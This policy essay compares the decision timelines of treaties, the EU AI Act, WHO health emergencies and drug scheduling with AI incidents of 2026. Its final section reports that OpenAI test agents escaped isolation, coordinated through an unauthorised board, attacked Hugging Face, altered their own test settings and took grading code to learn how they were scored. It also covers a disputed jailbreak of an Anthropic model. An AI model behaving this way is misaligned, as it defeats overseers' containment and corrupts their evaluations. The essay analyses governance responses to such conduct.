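Ratification is often the longest part of treaty-making. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997, according to NTI's *CWC Text Excerpts*. It could take effect only 180 days after the 65th ratification, which came on 31 October 1996. After years of negotiation, governments took 1,387 of the 1,567 days between opening and entry into force to collect the ratifications.

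Amending the main text of the convention would also be slow. At least a third of the member states must support holding an amendment conference. A majority of all members must then vote for the amendment, with none voting against, and every state that voted for it must ratify it. The convention exempts the chemical list from this procedure and applies the shorter timetable to every change to the list.

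The EU's AI Act took about as long, even though it did not need ratification. The European Commission published a white paper in February 2020 and the draft law in April 2021. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a compromise in December 2023, and the final text dates from 13 June 2024. The duties on developers of general-purpose models, including the leading chatbots, began to apply on 2 August 2025, just over four years and three months after the draft law was published.

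This total overstates how long legislators needed to deal with general-purpose models. The 2021 draft had no separate duties for these models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. The duties began to apply about 32 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, 44 months after the release.

EU institutions can move much faster. The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act on 19 November 2025. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, about eight months after the proposal. This law was easier to pass because it simplified rules and postponed some that were due to apply in August 2026, which gave companies and governments that wanted relief a deadline. A proposal for new restrictions would probably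 meet more resistance, so eight months is closer to the minimum for an EU law than to the typical time.

### Applying the AI Act to a particular model

The AI Act puts stricter duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a model can come under these duties without a new law. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model normally belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that the model will reach it. The developer can argue that the model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. No committee has to meet, so this is one of the quickest ordinary procedures in these regimes.

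The Commission can also designate a less heavily trained model because of its abilities or impact. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, it may do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The article sets no deadline for designation, so how long it takes depends on how much evidence officials want.

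People can still use a designated model, but its developer has to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) explains that the Commission can also demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. These measures can include withdrawing the model from the market. Designation and withdrawal are separate decisions, so a regulator who wants to prevent a release has to count the time both take.

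Changing the threshold takes longer than applying it. The European Commission can change it through a delegated act, a rule written under powers granted by the legislature. *Article 97* of the AI Act gives the Commission this power for five years from 1 August 2024, and the period renews unless the Parliament or the Council of member states opposes it. Each body has three months to object to a particular delegated act and can extend that period by another three. Scholefield and colleagues cite Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who argue for revising computing thresholds as often as every couple of months. The EU procedure is too slow for that, because the objection period alone lasts longer. The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026, two years after the AI Act took effect.

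#### The scientific panel and its alerts

The panel of 60 independent experts can issue a qualified alert by simple majority if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires the alert to give reasons and describe the facts. The Commission must inform the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, before using its powers to assess the matter, but it does not need the Board's approval. The Board met on 18 November 2026 and expected to meet next in early March, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. If the Commission had needed a vote at a regular meeting, missing one could have delayed the assessment by more than three months.

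The Commission did not appoint the panel until the Act had been in force for 22 months, and nobody could issue an alert before then. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) reports that the Commission opened applications on 16 June 2025 and appointed the members on 1 June 2026.

The panel does not appear to have issued an alert by late November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, mentions no alert among the panel's activities. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October and contributed questions to the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, the first large test of the Act's enforcement powers.

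Those inquiries concern the summer's escapes from testing environments, including the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October, and formal investigations might open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure.

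Part of the difficulty is legal. The Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the exemption covers models that escape from a test. The Commission also had no enforcement powers until 2 August, after OpenAI's disclosure. The next case may go faster if this one settles the scope of the law.

Even a clear law can miss a new case if its list is too narrow. On 20 August 2020, ten weeks after the Novichok listing took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The OPCW reported on 6 October that the poison resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not on the list. Applying the list took 47 days, less than a tenth of the time from the proposal to the new listing. A treaty that named particular AI models or narrow test scores would have the same weakness.

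### Reports and meetings on AI

International bodies on AI mostly work on a yearly cycle, and none of those below can make a binding determination. The International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025 and February 2026. It also had two shorter updates in October and November 2025, so new evidence can be published between editions.

The United Nations took longer to set up its process. In September 2024, its member states agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly settled the terms for both in August 2025, and the panel's 40 members took up their appointments in early 2026. The panel is to produce one summary report a year for the Dialogue, whose first two sessions were set for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It can also write briefs on particular topics.

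For a state without a frontier developer, these bodies are useful mainly as a source of evidence and a place to raise concerns. Any UN member can take part in the Dialogue, but only EU members and a few of their neighbours are guaranteed an expert on the AI Act's panel. A government that waited for the yearly report could learn of a dangerous ability months after an open model had acquired it.

### The timings compared

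Some cases in the table start with a public event and others with a formal proposal, so their totals are only roughly comparable.

| Decision | Clock starts | Adopted or decided | Takes effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New treaty or law** | | | | |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Opens for signature, January 1993 | Last ratification needed, October 1996 | April 1997 | 4 years 3 months |
| Montreal Protocol | Ozone hole paper, May 1985 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 3 years 7 months |
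| Nuclear accident notification | Chernobyl, April 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 6 months |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Changes to the AI Act | Proposal, November 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 | 8 months |
| **Change to a list or limit** | | | | |
| Novichok agents | Attack, March 2018 | November 2019 | June 2020 | 2 years 3 months |
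| Earlier end to HCFCs | Proposals, March 2007 | September 2007 | May 2008 | 14 months |
| Carfentanil | US warning, September 2016 | March 2018 | On receipt of notice | About 18 months |
| Intrusion software | Plenary, December 2013 | December 2013 | December 2014 (EU), March 2022 (US) | 1 to 8 years |
| **Existing rule, new case** | | | | |
| Navalny poisoning | Attack, August 2020 | October 2020 | Finding only | 47 days |
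| AI Act notification | Model reaches 10^25 operations | Normally automatic | Notice due in two weeks | 14 days at most |
| EU inquiry into escaped agents | Disclosure, July 2026 | None by 6 December | – | Over 4 months so far |

None of the changes to lists was quick enough to finish in the two to five months before an open model catches up. Two of the three applications of an existing rule were quick enough, but neither stopped anyone from doing anything.

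### Where the time goes and whom the delays protect

Gathering evidence took only 39 of the 826 days in the Novichok case, because a laboratory can identify a chemical from a sample. Gathering evidence about an AI model will often take longer, as METR's 113-day review of Anthropic's risk report did. Martino Lena says the EU's AI Office has to rely partly on developers' own definitions of what is safe and what counts as a conclusive evaluation. An AI treaty body that copied the chemical weapons timetable would probably spend more than 39 days gathering evidence.

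Much of the delay protected nobody, including the 187 days between the laboratory's confirmation and the proposal, which passed before any formal procedure had begun. Meeting schedules add to the delay. The chemical weapons conference meets once a year, usually for five working days, according to CBW Events' *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), and Russia's objection came more than seven months before the next session. A small foreign ministry can plan for one trip a year more easily than for several at short notice, but it gains little from waiting until November for a decision that everyone was ready to take in July.

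The 90-day objection period is more valuable to small states. Of the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, 152 have no seat on the Executive Council at any given time. During the objection period, any one of them can move the decision from the Council to the whole membership. The Director-General's evaluation also helps governments that have no expert laboratory of their own. The evaluation and the objection period together took 145 days in the Novichok case, about a sixth of the total.

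Consensus gives a small state a veto in theory, but small states can rarely withstand pressure from larger ones for long. In the Novichok case, a major power held out and won a concession. The Montreal Protocol's double majority may protect developing countries better, because they can block an adjustment together but no single state can block one. Ratification offers the most protection, since a treaty binds only states that consent to it. But ratification is slow, and it lets a state refuse a restriction that its neighbours need.

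The last 180 days give governments time to change their laws and inform their industries. That makes sense for chemicals, which companies in many countries make and trade. An order against one unreleased AI model mainly affects its developer and the developer's home state, so most governments would have nothing to change. They would need more time if the order also required them to remove copies of published weights from servers in their territory. An AI treaty could therefore allow a long period before general duties apply and almost none for a finding about a single model, without taking much away from smaller states.

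### The fastest treaty

Treaties can be made quickly. On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, and the Soviet government did not immediately tell neighbouring countries. Experts drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in four weeks that summer. The International Atomic Energy Agency's members adopted it on 26 September, and it entered into force on 27 October, 184 days after the accident.

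Several things made this possible. The experts could build on guidelines the agency had published on the same subject in 1985. The treaty needed the consent of only three states to take effect. It also imposes only light obligations, since it requires a country to report an accident but does not restrict how anyone builds or runs a reactor.

States have also agreed quickly on restrictions. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened final talks on a partial nuclear test ban on 15 July 1963, and the treaty took effect 87 days later, on 10 October. But they had been negotiating about test bans since the 1950s, and only those three had to ratify the treaty for it to take effect. Other countries could join but had little part in writing it.

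Both cases suggest that a treaty can be quick if a draft exists, the most important states want it and few ratifications are needed. In late 2026, a treaty restricting frontier AI lacked support from one of those states. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the United States opposed international regulation. The EU supported an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety, and Canada had proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, hoped that the new US Congress would be more open to talks on global rules but expected them to take time. A duty to report dangerous capabilities, modelled on the 1986 convention, would be a smaller commitment for the United States than a power to stop a release. It would also give states without a frontier AI developer the early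 evidence they now lack.

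## Timing the emergency procedures of other fields

Public health and drug control already have emergency powers like those some people propose for AI. These powers can take effect within days or weeks, but officials often wait to use them, and temporary measures sometimes last for years.

### Who declares an international health emergency

The International Health Regulations are binding rules on the spread of disease between countries. They allow the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". Such an emergency is an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) contains the current procedure.

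1. A state notifies WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may qualify. WHO can also use reports from other sources, but it must first ask the state concerned to verify them, and the state has 24 hours to reply.
2. If the Director-General thinks there is an emergency, he or she consults the affected state.
3. If they agree, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts what to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency at all.
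4. The Director-General takes the final decision and issues temporary recommendations. These expire after three months unless WHO renews them.

The committee only advises, and WHO's recommendations do not bind governments, so a declaration is not a determination in the sense used here. It can still have legal effects. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) notes that governments cited the COVID-19 declaration in their emergency decrees and that courts considered it when judging whether restrictions were lawful.

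### Fast powers that officials used late

| Emergency | First official report | Declaration | Days | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | March 2016 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | May 2023 |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 | May 2023 |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 | In force in late November 2026 |

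The procedure itself accounted for little of the delay in declaring Ebola an emergency in 2014. Leaked documents show that on 4 June senior WHO staff in Africa suggested declaring one. According to Medical Xpress (2015), a memo to the Director-General six days later warned that the affected countries might see a declaration, or even a committee meeting, as a "hostile act". CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show* adds that officials worried about the countries' economies and the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. WHO denied that politics played a part.

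The independent Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015) found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration. The hypothetical conference of states in the first section completed its whole procedure in 65 days, the same time that passed between 4 June and 8 August. By May 2015 the epidemic had killed more than 11,000 people, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015), though nobody can say how many of them an earlier declaration would have saved.

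Officials also had reason to worry about raising a false alarm. WHO had declared an emergency over swine flu in April 2009, within days of learning about the new virus. The pandemic turned out milder than many had feared, and critics in the Council of Europe accused WHO of exaggerating the danger. An official who remembers such criticism may wait for more evidence than the rules require.

The evidence on COVID-19 was incomplete when the Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020. The committee split, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency. He declared one a week later, after the committee had met again and changed its advice. In that week, confirmed cases rose from about 580 to about 7,800, partly because China was testing more people. Even after the declaration, many governments did little until March.

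WHO declared mpox an emergency sooner because the final decision belonged to one person, Tedros, rather than to its emergency committee. His authority to overrule the committee made no difference in June 2022, when it advised against declaring an emergency and he followed its advice. When the committee met again on 21 July, nine members were against and six in favour. Tedros overruled the majority two days later. In October the committee agreed that the outbreak was still an emergency, which supports his judgement.

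WHO's emergencies can also be hard to end. WHO declared a polio emergency in May 2014 and was still renewing it in October 2025. Under the Regulations, temporary recommendations may not continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration, but neither that limit nor the three-month expiry ended the measures. This was not simple neglect, because polio remained a real threat and WHO's experts reviewed the case every few months.

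### The quick declaration of 2026

In May 2026, WHO Director-General Tedros declared an emergency over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda before the Emergency Committee had met, which no Director-General had done before (WHO, 2026). He had consulted both countries' health ministers. The committee met two days after the declaration and agreed with him, and WHO issued its first temporary recommendations on 22 May (WHO, *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026).

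The provision behind this shortcut, which lets the Director-General turn to the committee for recommendations once the affected state agrees, dates from 2005, so his predecessors could probably have used it too. The 2024 amendments to the Regulations, which took effect for most states in September 2025, mainly added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, a communicable disease must require rapid international action, and it must either be spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. Even then, WHO can't give governments orders. After the 2014 delays, the independent panel had suggested a lower level of alert, which officials could have used earlier and with less fear of a false alarm, but the amendments did not add one.

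The timeline shows that a quick official controls little of the decision time (D). WHO dates the first known patient's symptoms to 24 April. Magome (2026), in *The Ebola outbreak started weeks ago, officials say*, reports that field tests on 30 April came back negative because they were designed for the virus behind most of Congo's earlier outbreaks, and this was a rarer one called Bundibugyo. WHO received an alert on 5 May, a laboratory identified the virus on 15 May, and the declaration followed two days later. Detecting the outbreak and identifying the virus took 21 of the 23 days between the first symptoms and the declaration.

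The outbreak already had 246 suspected cases when it was confirmed, five times as many as when the West African epidemic became public in March 2014, according to Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026). In August, Tedros said the epidemic "had a big head start" (Xinhua, *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge*, 2026). The Emergency Committee reviewed the declaration that month and advised keeping it. By 17 November, WHO had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. A faster declaration alone would probably not have stopped the epidemic, because there was no approved vaccine for this virus and fighting in the region hampered health workers. Better tests in April might have helped more. AI evaluators face a similar problem, since a model can pass a test for one dangerous ability and still have another that nobody tested for.

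The countries that had cooperated were then penalised with travel restrictions, although WHO had advised other governments not to close their borders or restrict travel. Völkerrechtsblog reports that the United States banned travellers from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan within days, and that Canada suspended immigration documents for their residents for 90 days. It warns that such bans discourage governments from reporting the next outbreak.

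### Temporary scheduling of drugs in the United States

American drug law lets an agency issue emergency orders that are legally binding. Adding a drug to Schedule I, the strictest category of illegal drugs, normally requires a scientific assessment and an opportunity for a hearing. But the U.S. Code's *Title 21* lets the Attorney General add one temporarily if this is necessary "to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Attorney General has delegated this power to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

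For a temporary order, the DEA has to consider only three of the usual eight factors: the pattern of abuse, its extent, and the risk to public health. It must notify the Department of Health and Human Services and consider its comments, but the department cannot stop the order as it could in an ordinary case. The DEA must publish notice of its intention at least 30 days before issuing the order. The order lasts two years, and the DEA can extend it by a year while it works on a permanent rule. Congress doubled both the initial term and the extension in 2012.

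Courts can't review the temporary order directly, but the Supreme Court said in *Touby v. United States* (1991) that a person facing prosecution under such an order can challenge it in their defence. In practice, the notice period can be a stronger check. On 31 August 2016 the DEA announced that it would temporarily ban the main active substances in kratom, a plant that some people use for pain or to ease opioid withdrawal. Protests from users and objections from members of Congress led the DEA to withdraw the plan on 13 October, before the ban took effect.

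The same 30 days would be a serious weakness in an AI law. In the middle version of the first section's invented case, the developer planned to publish its model's weights 28 days after the first evidence. A 30-day notice would have warned the developer but expired two days after the planned publication. An AI regulator could instead stop publication immediately and hear objections over the next 30 days, which would keep the benefit of notice.

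### The fentanyl order that became permanent

Drug makers can avoid a ban by slightly altering a molecule. By 2017, chemists were producing new variants of fentanyl, a powerful opioid, faster than the DEA could list them one at a time. On 29 December 2017, the DEA (2017) gave notice that it would temporarily ban "fentanyl-related substances" as a class. The order took effect 39 days later, on 6 February 2018. It covered any substance that had certain changes to fentanyl's structure and was not already listed, including substances nobody had made yet.

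On its own authority, the DEA could have kept the order in force for at most three years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances*, Congress passed legislation to control the class temporarily after the DEA's order. Congress extended these controls repeatedly, often in spending bills, and made them permanent in July 2025, nearly seven and a half years after the temporary ban began.

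Scientists objected that the class could include harmless substances, perhaps even overdose treatments, and that the strict rules made these hard to study. The DEA had defined the class by chemical structure, but a drug's danger depends on its effect on the body. A threshold for training computation has the same weakness. A class-wide order is still useful when variants are easy to make. An AI regulator might need one to cover newer checkpoints and rivals' models, along with a quick way to exempt models that turn out to be safe.

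The repeated extensions of the fentanyl ban may have been justified, since the danger continued and elected legislators voted for each one. But the deadline was meant to force a decision, and Congress instead passed a series of short postponements that let it avoid settling the scientists' objections. Few legislators wanted to be responsible for letting the ban lapse, because that would have made new fentanyl variants easier to sell. The same pressure would make it hard to lift restrictions on an AI model that officials had once called dangerous.

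### Provisional control under the UN drug treaties

Under the 1961 drug treaty, once a government or WHO has proposed a substance for control, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs can require all parties to apply the treaty's Schedule I controls provisionally while WHO's experts complete their assessment. The controls end or become permanent when the Commission makes its final decision. The 1971 treaty on psychotropic substances only requires governments to consider provisional controls, and each government decides whether to apply them.

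Under the 1961 treaty, the parties can adopt provisional controls before the experts report, but they still need a vote by the Commission, the same 53 states that take the final vote. If a government had proposed provisional controls on carfentanil, the opioid in the previous section, soon after the American warning of September 2016, the Commission could have imposed them at its meeting in March 2017. That is a year before it actually approved control, in March 2018. About six months would still have passed since the warning, but waiting for the Commission would have let its small member states keep their vote.

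| | WHO emergency | US temporary scheduling | Provisional control, 1961 treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | Director-General | DEA | Commission of 53 states |
| **Main wait before acting** | Consultation, 48 hours if states disagree | 30 days' notice | Next vote of the Commission |
| **Binding** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Time limit** | 3 months, renewable | 2 years, plus 1 | Until the final decision |
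| **Role of outsiders** | Affected states consulted, experts advise | Health department comments, public can object | Member states vote |

The fastest of these powers cannot bind anyone, and the binding ones require a notice period or a vote. Governments were probably more willing to let one official declare a health emergency because they could ignore the resulting recommendations. An emergency determination on AI would have to be both immediate and binding, so each of these precedents supports only part of it.

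### Who can examine the evidence

The comparison with AI is weakest on access to evidence. People outside the deciding body can test samples of a virus or a drug. In May 2026, laboratories in Congo and Uganda each identified the Bundibugyo virus, Uganda's because a patient had crossed the border. Police laboratories can analyse a seized drug without the manufacturer's help. But a foreign government has nothing to test while a model is still inside a company. Chatham House notes that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail.

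After release, outsiders can test the model, but by then much of the available time (W) may have passed. An AI treaty could provide evidence earlier by borrowing WHO's rules on outside reports. A whistleblower or an evaluator could report a danger, the developer's home state would have 24 hours to reply, and the treaty body could inform other governments if that state refused to cooperate. A state without a frontier developer would benefit more from this than from a vote on a finding for which it had no evidence.

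Developers also have some of the same reasons to stay silent as governments that fear a travel ban. If one company reports a dangerous ability and has to stop, while a rival with a similar model carries on, the next company will be slower to report. A regulator can reduce this problem by immediately testing the rival's models and restricting any that have the same ability.

Emergency decisions in other fields also rest on different evidence. Health officials usually respond to people who are already ill, and the DEA's temporary power relies largely on a record of actual abuse. An AI regulator that waited for similar proof could act only after the first serious misuse. To act before release, it has to rely on tests, which are easier to dispute than actual cases of illness. False alarms would therefore probably be more common, or at least harder to rule out.

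Compliance may be easier to secure for AI than in other fields. Stopping an epidemic takes thousands of health workers and the cooperation of the public, and a drug ban has to reach every dealer. A company can switch off a hosted model itself, as Anthropic did after the US export-control order of June 2026. An emergency order could therefore achieve more against a hosted model than a declaration achieves against a virus. This advantage is smaller for published weights, because the company can't switch off copies that others have downloaded.

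### Crises and the institutions that already exist

In a Chatham House study comparing three earlier crises, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely lead to new ones. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries could act quickly because they already had the authority, staff and data. If they are right, a serious AI incident is unlikely to make governments create the powers they now lack, though some people expect it to.

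In May 2017, the WannaCry malware locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. No international institution had jurisdiction or a prepared response. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a web domain. An international panel that needed eight days would have acted too late to stop the spread, even with full emergency powers. The attackers used a known weakness, so fixing the software earlier would have prevented much of the damage.

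The response to COVID-19 shows that having an emergency procedure may not be enough. WHO had a committee, a legal definition of an emergency and the power to declare one, but it could not enforce its recommendations, and governments did not coordinate their responses. Chatham House attributes this failure partly to disputes over the origin of the virus and distrust of experts. An AI incident could produce similar disputes, especially if one company held the evidence and its home government wanted to protect the company.

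Three cases are too few to show how often crises create new institutions, but even the quick treaty after Chernobyl built on an existing agency's work. No international body can yet make a binding determination about an AI model, so a crisis now would mainly strengthen national governments that already have powers over the developers. After the financial crisis, developing countries had little influence on the new banking rules, even though the crisis hurt them.

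One of the financial reforms reduced the need for emergency decisions. Regulators now score the world's largest banks, and a bank whose score passes a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. The automatic rules for AI models described in the first section would work the same way.

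## Checking the comparison against events of 2026

Four events of 2026 allow a comparison of available time (W) and decision time (D) using real dates. The US government cut off access to two Anthropic models in June, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI shelved a model in September. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in internet cryptography. Only the June order comes close to an emergency determination, but the other three cases help test whether one would have been useful.

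### The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards against uses such as hacking, while Mythos 5 went to a smaller group with some of those safeguards lifted. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

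- **Before 9 June:** Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers spend weeks trying to break Fable's safeguards. None finds a "universal jailbreak", a bypass that works for a wide range of hacking tasks.
- **9 June:** Anthropic releases Fable 5.
- **By 12 June:** the government learns of a possible bypass.
- **12 June, 5:21 pm in Washington:** Anthropic receives a letter from the Commerce Department that bars all foreign nationals from both models. The company reportedly has 90 minutes to comply.
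- **Night of 12 June:** Anthropic disables both models for everyone.
- **Week of 22 June:** the government lets more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again.
- **30 June:** the department lifts the controls.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 starts to return worldwide.

The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality. The government has not published its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department most likely used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that a new rule normally needs. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable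 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

It is unclear whether the export rules cover foreign customers' remote use of a model. The weights never left Anthropic's servers, and regulators have not traditionally treated remote use of American software as an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the rules to remote access. Anthropic complied with the order within hours, but a company that challenged such an order in court might delay it considerably.

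#### Two accounts of the danger

In the government's version, given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had shown that it could get past Fable's safeguards. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls when the company refused. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* adds that officials may have feared that a China-linked group would use the bypass, though this rests on anonymous sources.

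Anthropic says the letter gave no details and that officials offered only verbal evidence. In its account, the technique was to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that had identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a bypass.

Both accounts leave gaps. Anthropic could check only the examples it had seen, and a bypass that finds minor flaws in one codebase might find serious ones in another. The government made a much stronger claim, but three days after the order Rozenshtein judged that the facts were still unclear. The withdrawal does not settle the matter, because officials may have decided that they had overreacted, or Anthropic may have fixed the problem by then.

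If the government was right, W was very short, because anyone who discovered the bypass could use it on a model that was already public. D was also short, because Anthropic shut the model down within about three days of the first evidence, assuming the tester found the bypass after release. The hypothetical 65-day conference from the first section would have finished on 16 August. This would then be a case where an emergency power works and ordinary deliberation is too slow.

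The power would probably still have been needed under a default hold. Government testers had Fable for weeks before release and did not stop the release. A longer hold might have helped, but Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so people will keep finding new ones after release.

If Anthropic was right, the order prevented very little, because an attacker could have used GPT-5.5 instead. We can't determine which side was right by comparing W with D, because that comparison assumes there is credible evidence, and the two sides disagreed about whether there was any.

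#### A power without standards

Rozenshtein mainly objects that the power had no standards. He describes a "standardless export letter" that rested on disputed technical facts and personal conflicts. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a separate dispute. Rozenshtein wants Congress to decide whether the government should license frontier models and, if so, to set the standards and procedure. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it also wants this done through a statutory process, one "grounded in technical facts".

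The order therefore had only some of the features of an emergency determination. It was immediate and binding, but as far as is publicly known, it applied no stated threshold and provided for no independent review. It ended through negotiation. According to The Next Web, Anthropic promised to look for and address security problems, to tell the government of any malicious use it detected, and to contribute to standards for later models.

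Anthropic also said it would work with companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. If such a scale had existed on 12 June, the two sides could have argued about where this bypass belonged on it. That is a narrower question than whether the model was dangerous, and outside experts could have helped answer it.

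#### What a committee could have done in 18 days

The order lasted 18 days. A body that needs a month to convene could have done nothing in that time, but a standing committee could have done a good deal, because Anthropic's main claim was easy to test. Suppose that a committee had a duty to review every emergency order:

1. By 14 June, the committee meets. The World Health Organization's Emergency Committee met equally quickly after the Ebola declaration in May.
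2. By 16 June, the Commerce Department, Anthropic and the tester who found the bypass send in their evidence.
3. By 23 June, two laboratories try the bypass on Fable 5 and give the same tasks to GPT-5.5.
4. By 26 June, the committee hears both sides and confirms, narrows or lifts the order.

This hypothetical review would have ended a mistaken order only four days earlier than negotiation did. More usefully, it would have produced a reasoned finding on whether Fable was more dangerous than its rivals, which officials could have used in the next case. The committee could also have narrowed the order within days, for instance by exempting Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that controls on foreign staff might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

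As Anthropic describes the order, no foreign national could use either model, so a British or Kenyan member of the committee could not lawfully have tested the bypass. The same would have applied to AISI staff who had examined Fable's safeguards before release. If other states are to review an emergency order, it must exempt their testers.

Some governments did agree on a joint statement within those 18 days. On 22 June, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned about attacks that use frontier AI. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that the statement named no AI company. But the agencies may have begun drafting it before the order, and close allies can agree on general advice far more easily than a large treaty body can agree on a finding against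 one company's product.

### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored.

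- **19 May:** METR publishes its *Frontier Risk Report*, with its warning about rogue deployments inside AI companies.
- **July:** the break-in takes place, and OpenAI discloses it.
- **19 July:** according to OpenAI, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *AI #195*, five agents run commands on the company's own research computers, change settings of the test and retrieve private grading code.
- **26 August:** OpenAI publishes a report on the break-in.
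- **October:** the European Commission asks OpenAI for information.
- **16 November:** California sues OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported.

An outside body would almost certainly have been too late to stop the attack, because automated agents can do serious damage in hours and even the hypothetical three-member panel needs eight days. This is the third outcome, in which an emergency power is also too slow.

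A human decision could still have helped. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, so the company had, or could have had, some sign of trouble in time to act. An employee who was watching the test and had authority to stop it might have prevented the break-in. A regulator cannot itself make the decision to stop a test, but it can require the company to have such a person on duty.

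An automatic stop would be faster still. For example, a company could set its systems to end a test whenever an agent connects to anything outside the test environment. But OpenAI had supposedly isolated these agents already, and some of them later changed the settings of their own test. So the stop mechanism has to run on equipment the agents cannot reach, and someone needs to check this before the test begins.

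Officials could have made such rules by ordinary deliberation, because the general danger was visible well before July. METR's access to the companies' internal models ended on 16 March. If its evidence had gone straight to the hypothetical conference, binding rules for such tests could have been in effect by 20 May, at least six weeks before the break-in. If the conference had instead started when the report came out on 19 May, it would have finished on 23 July, four days after the agents got into OpenAI's research computers.

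These dates make the conference look more useful than it might have been. METR's warning was general and did not predict an attack on an outside platform. Member states might have seen no reason to act on it, or agreed on rules that the agents could have evaded. California's lawsuit may reveal more about what OpenAI could have foreseen.

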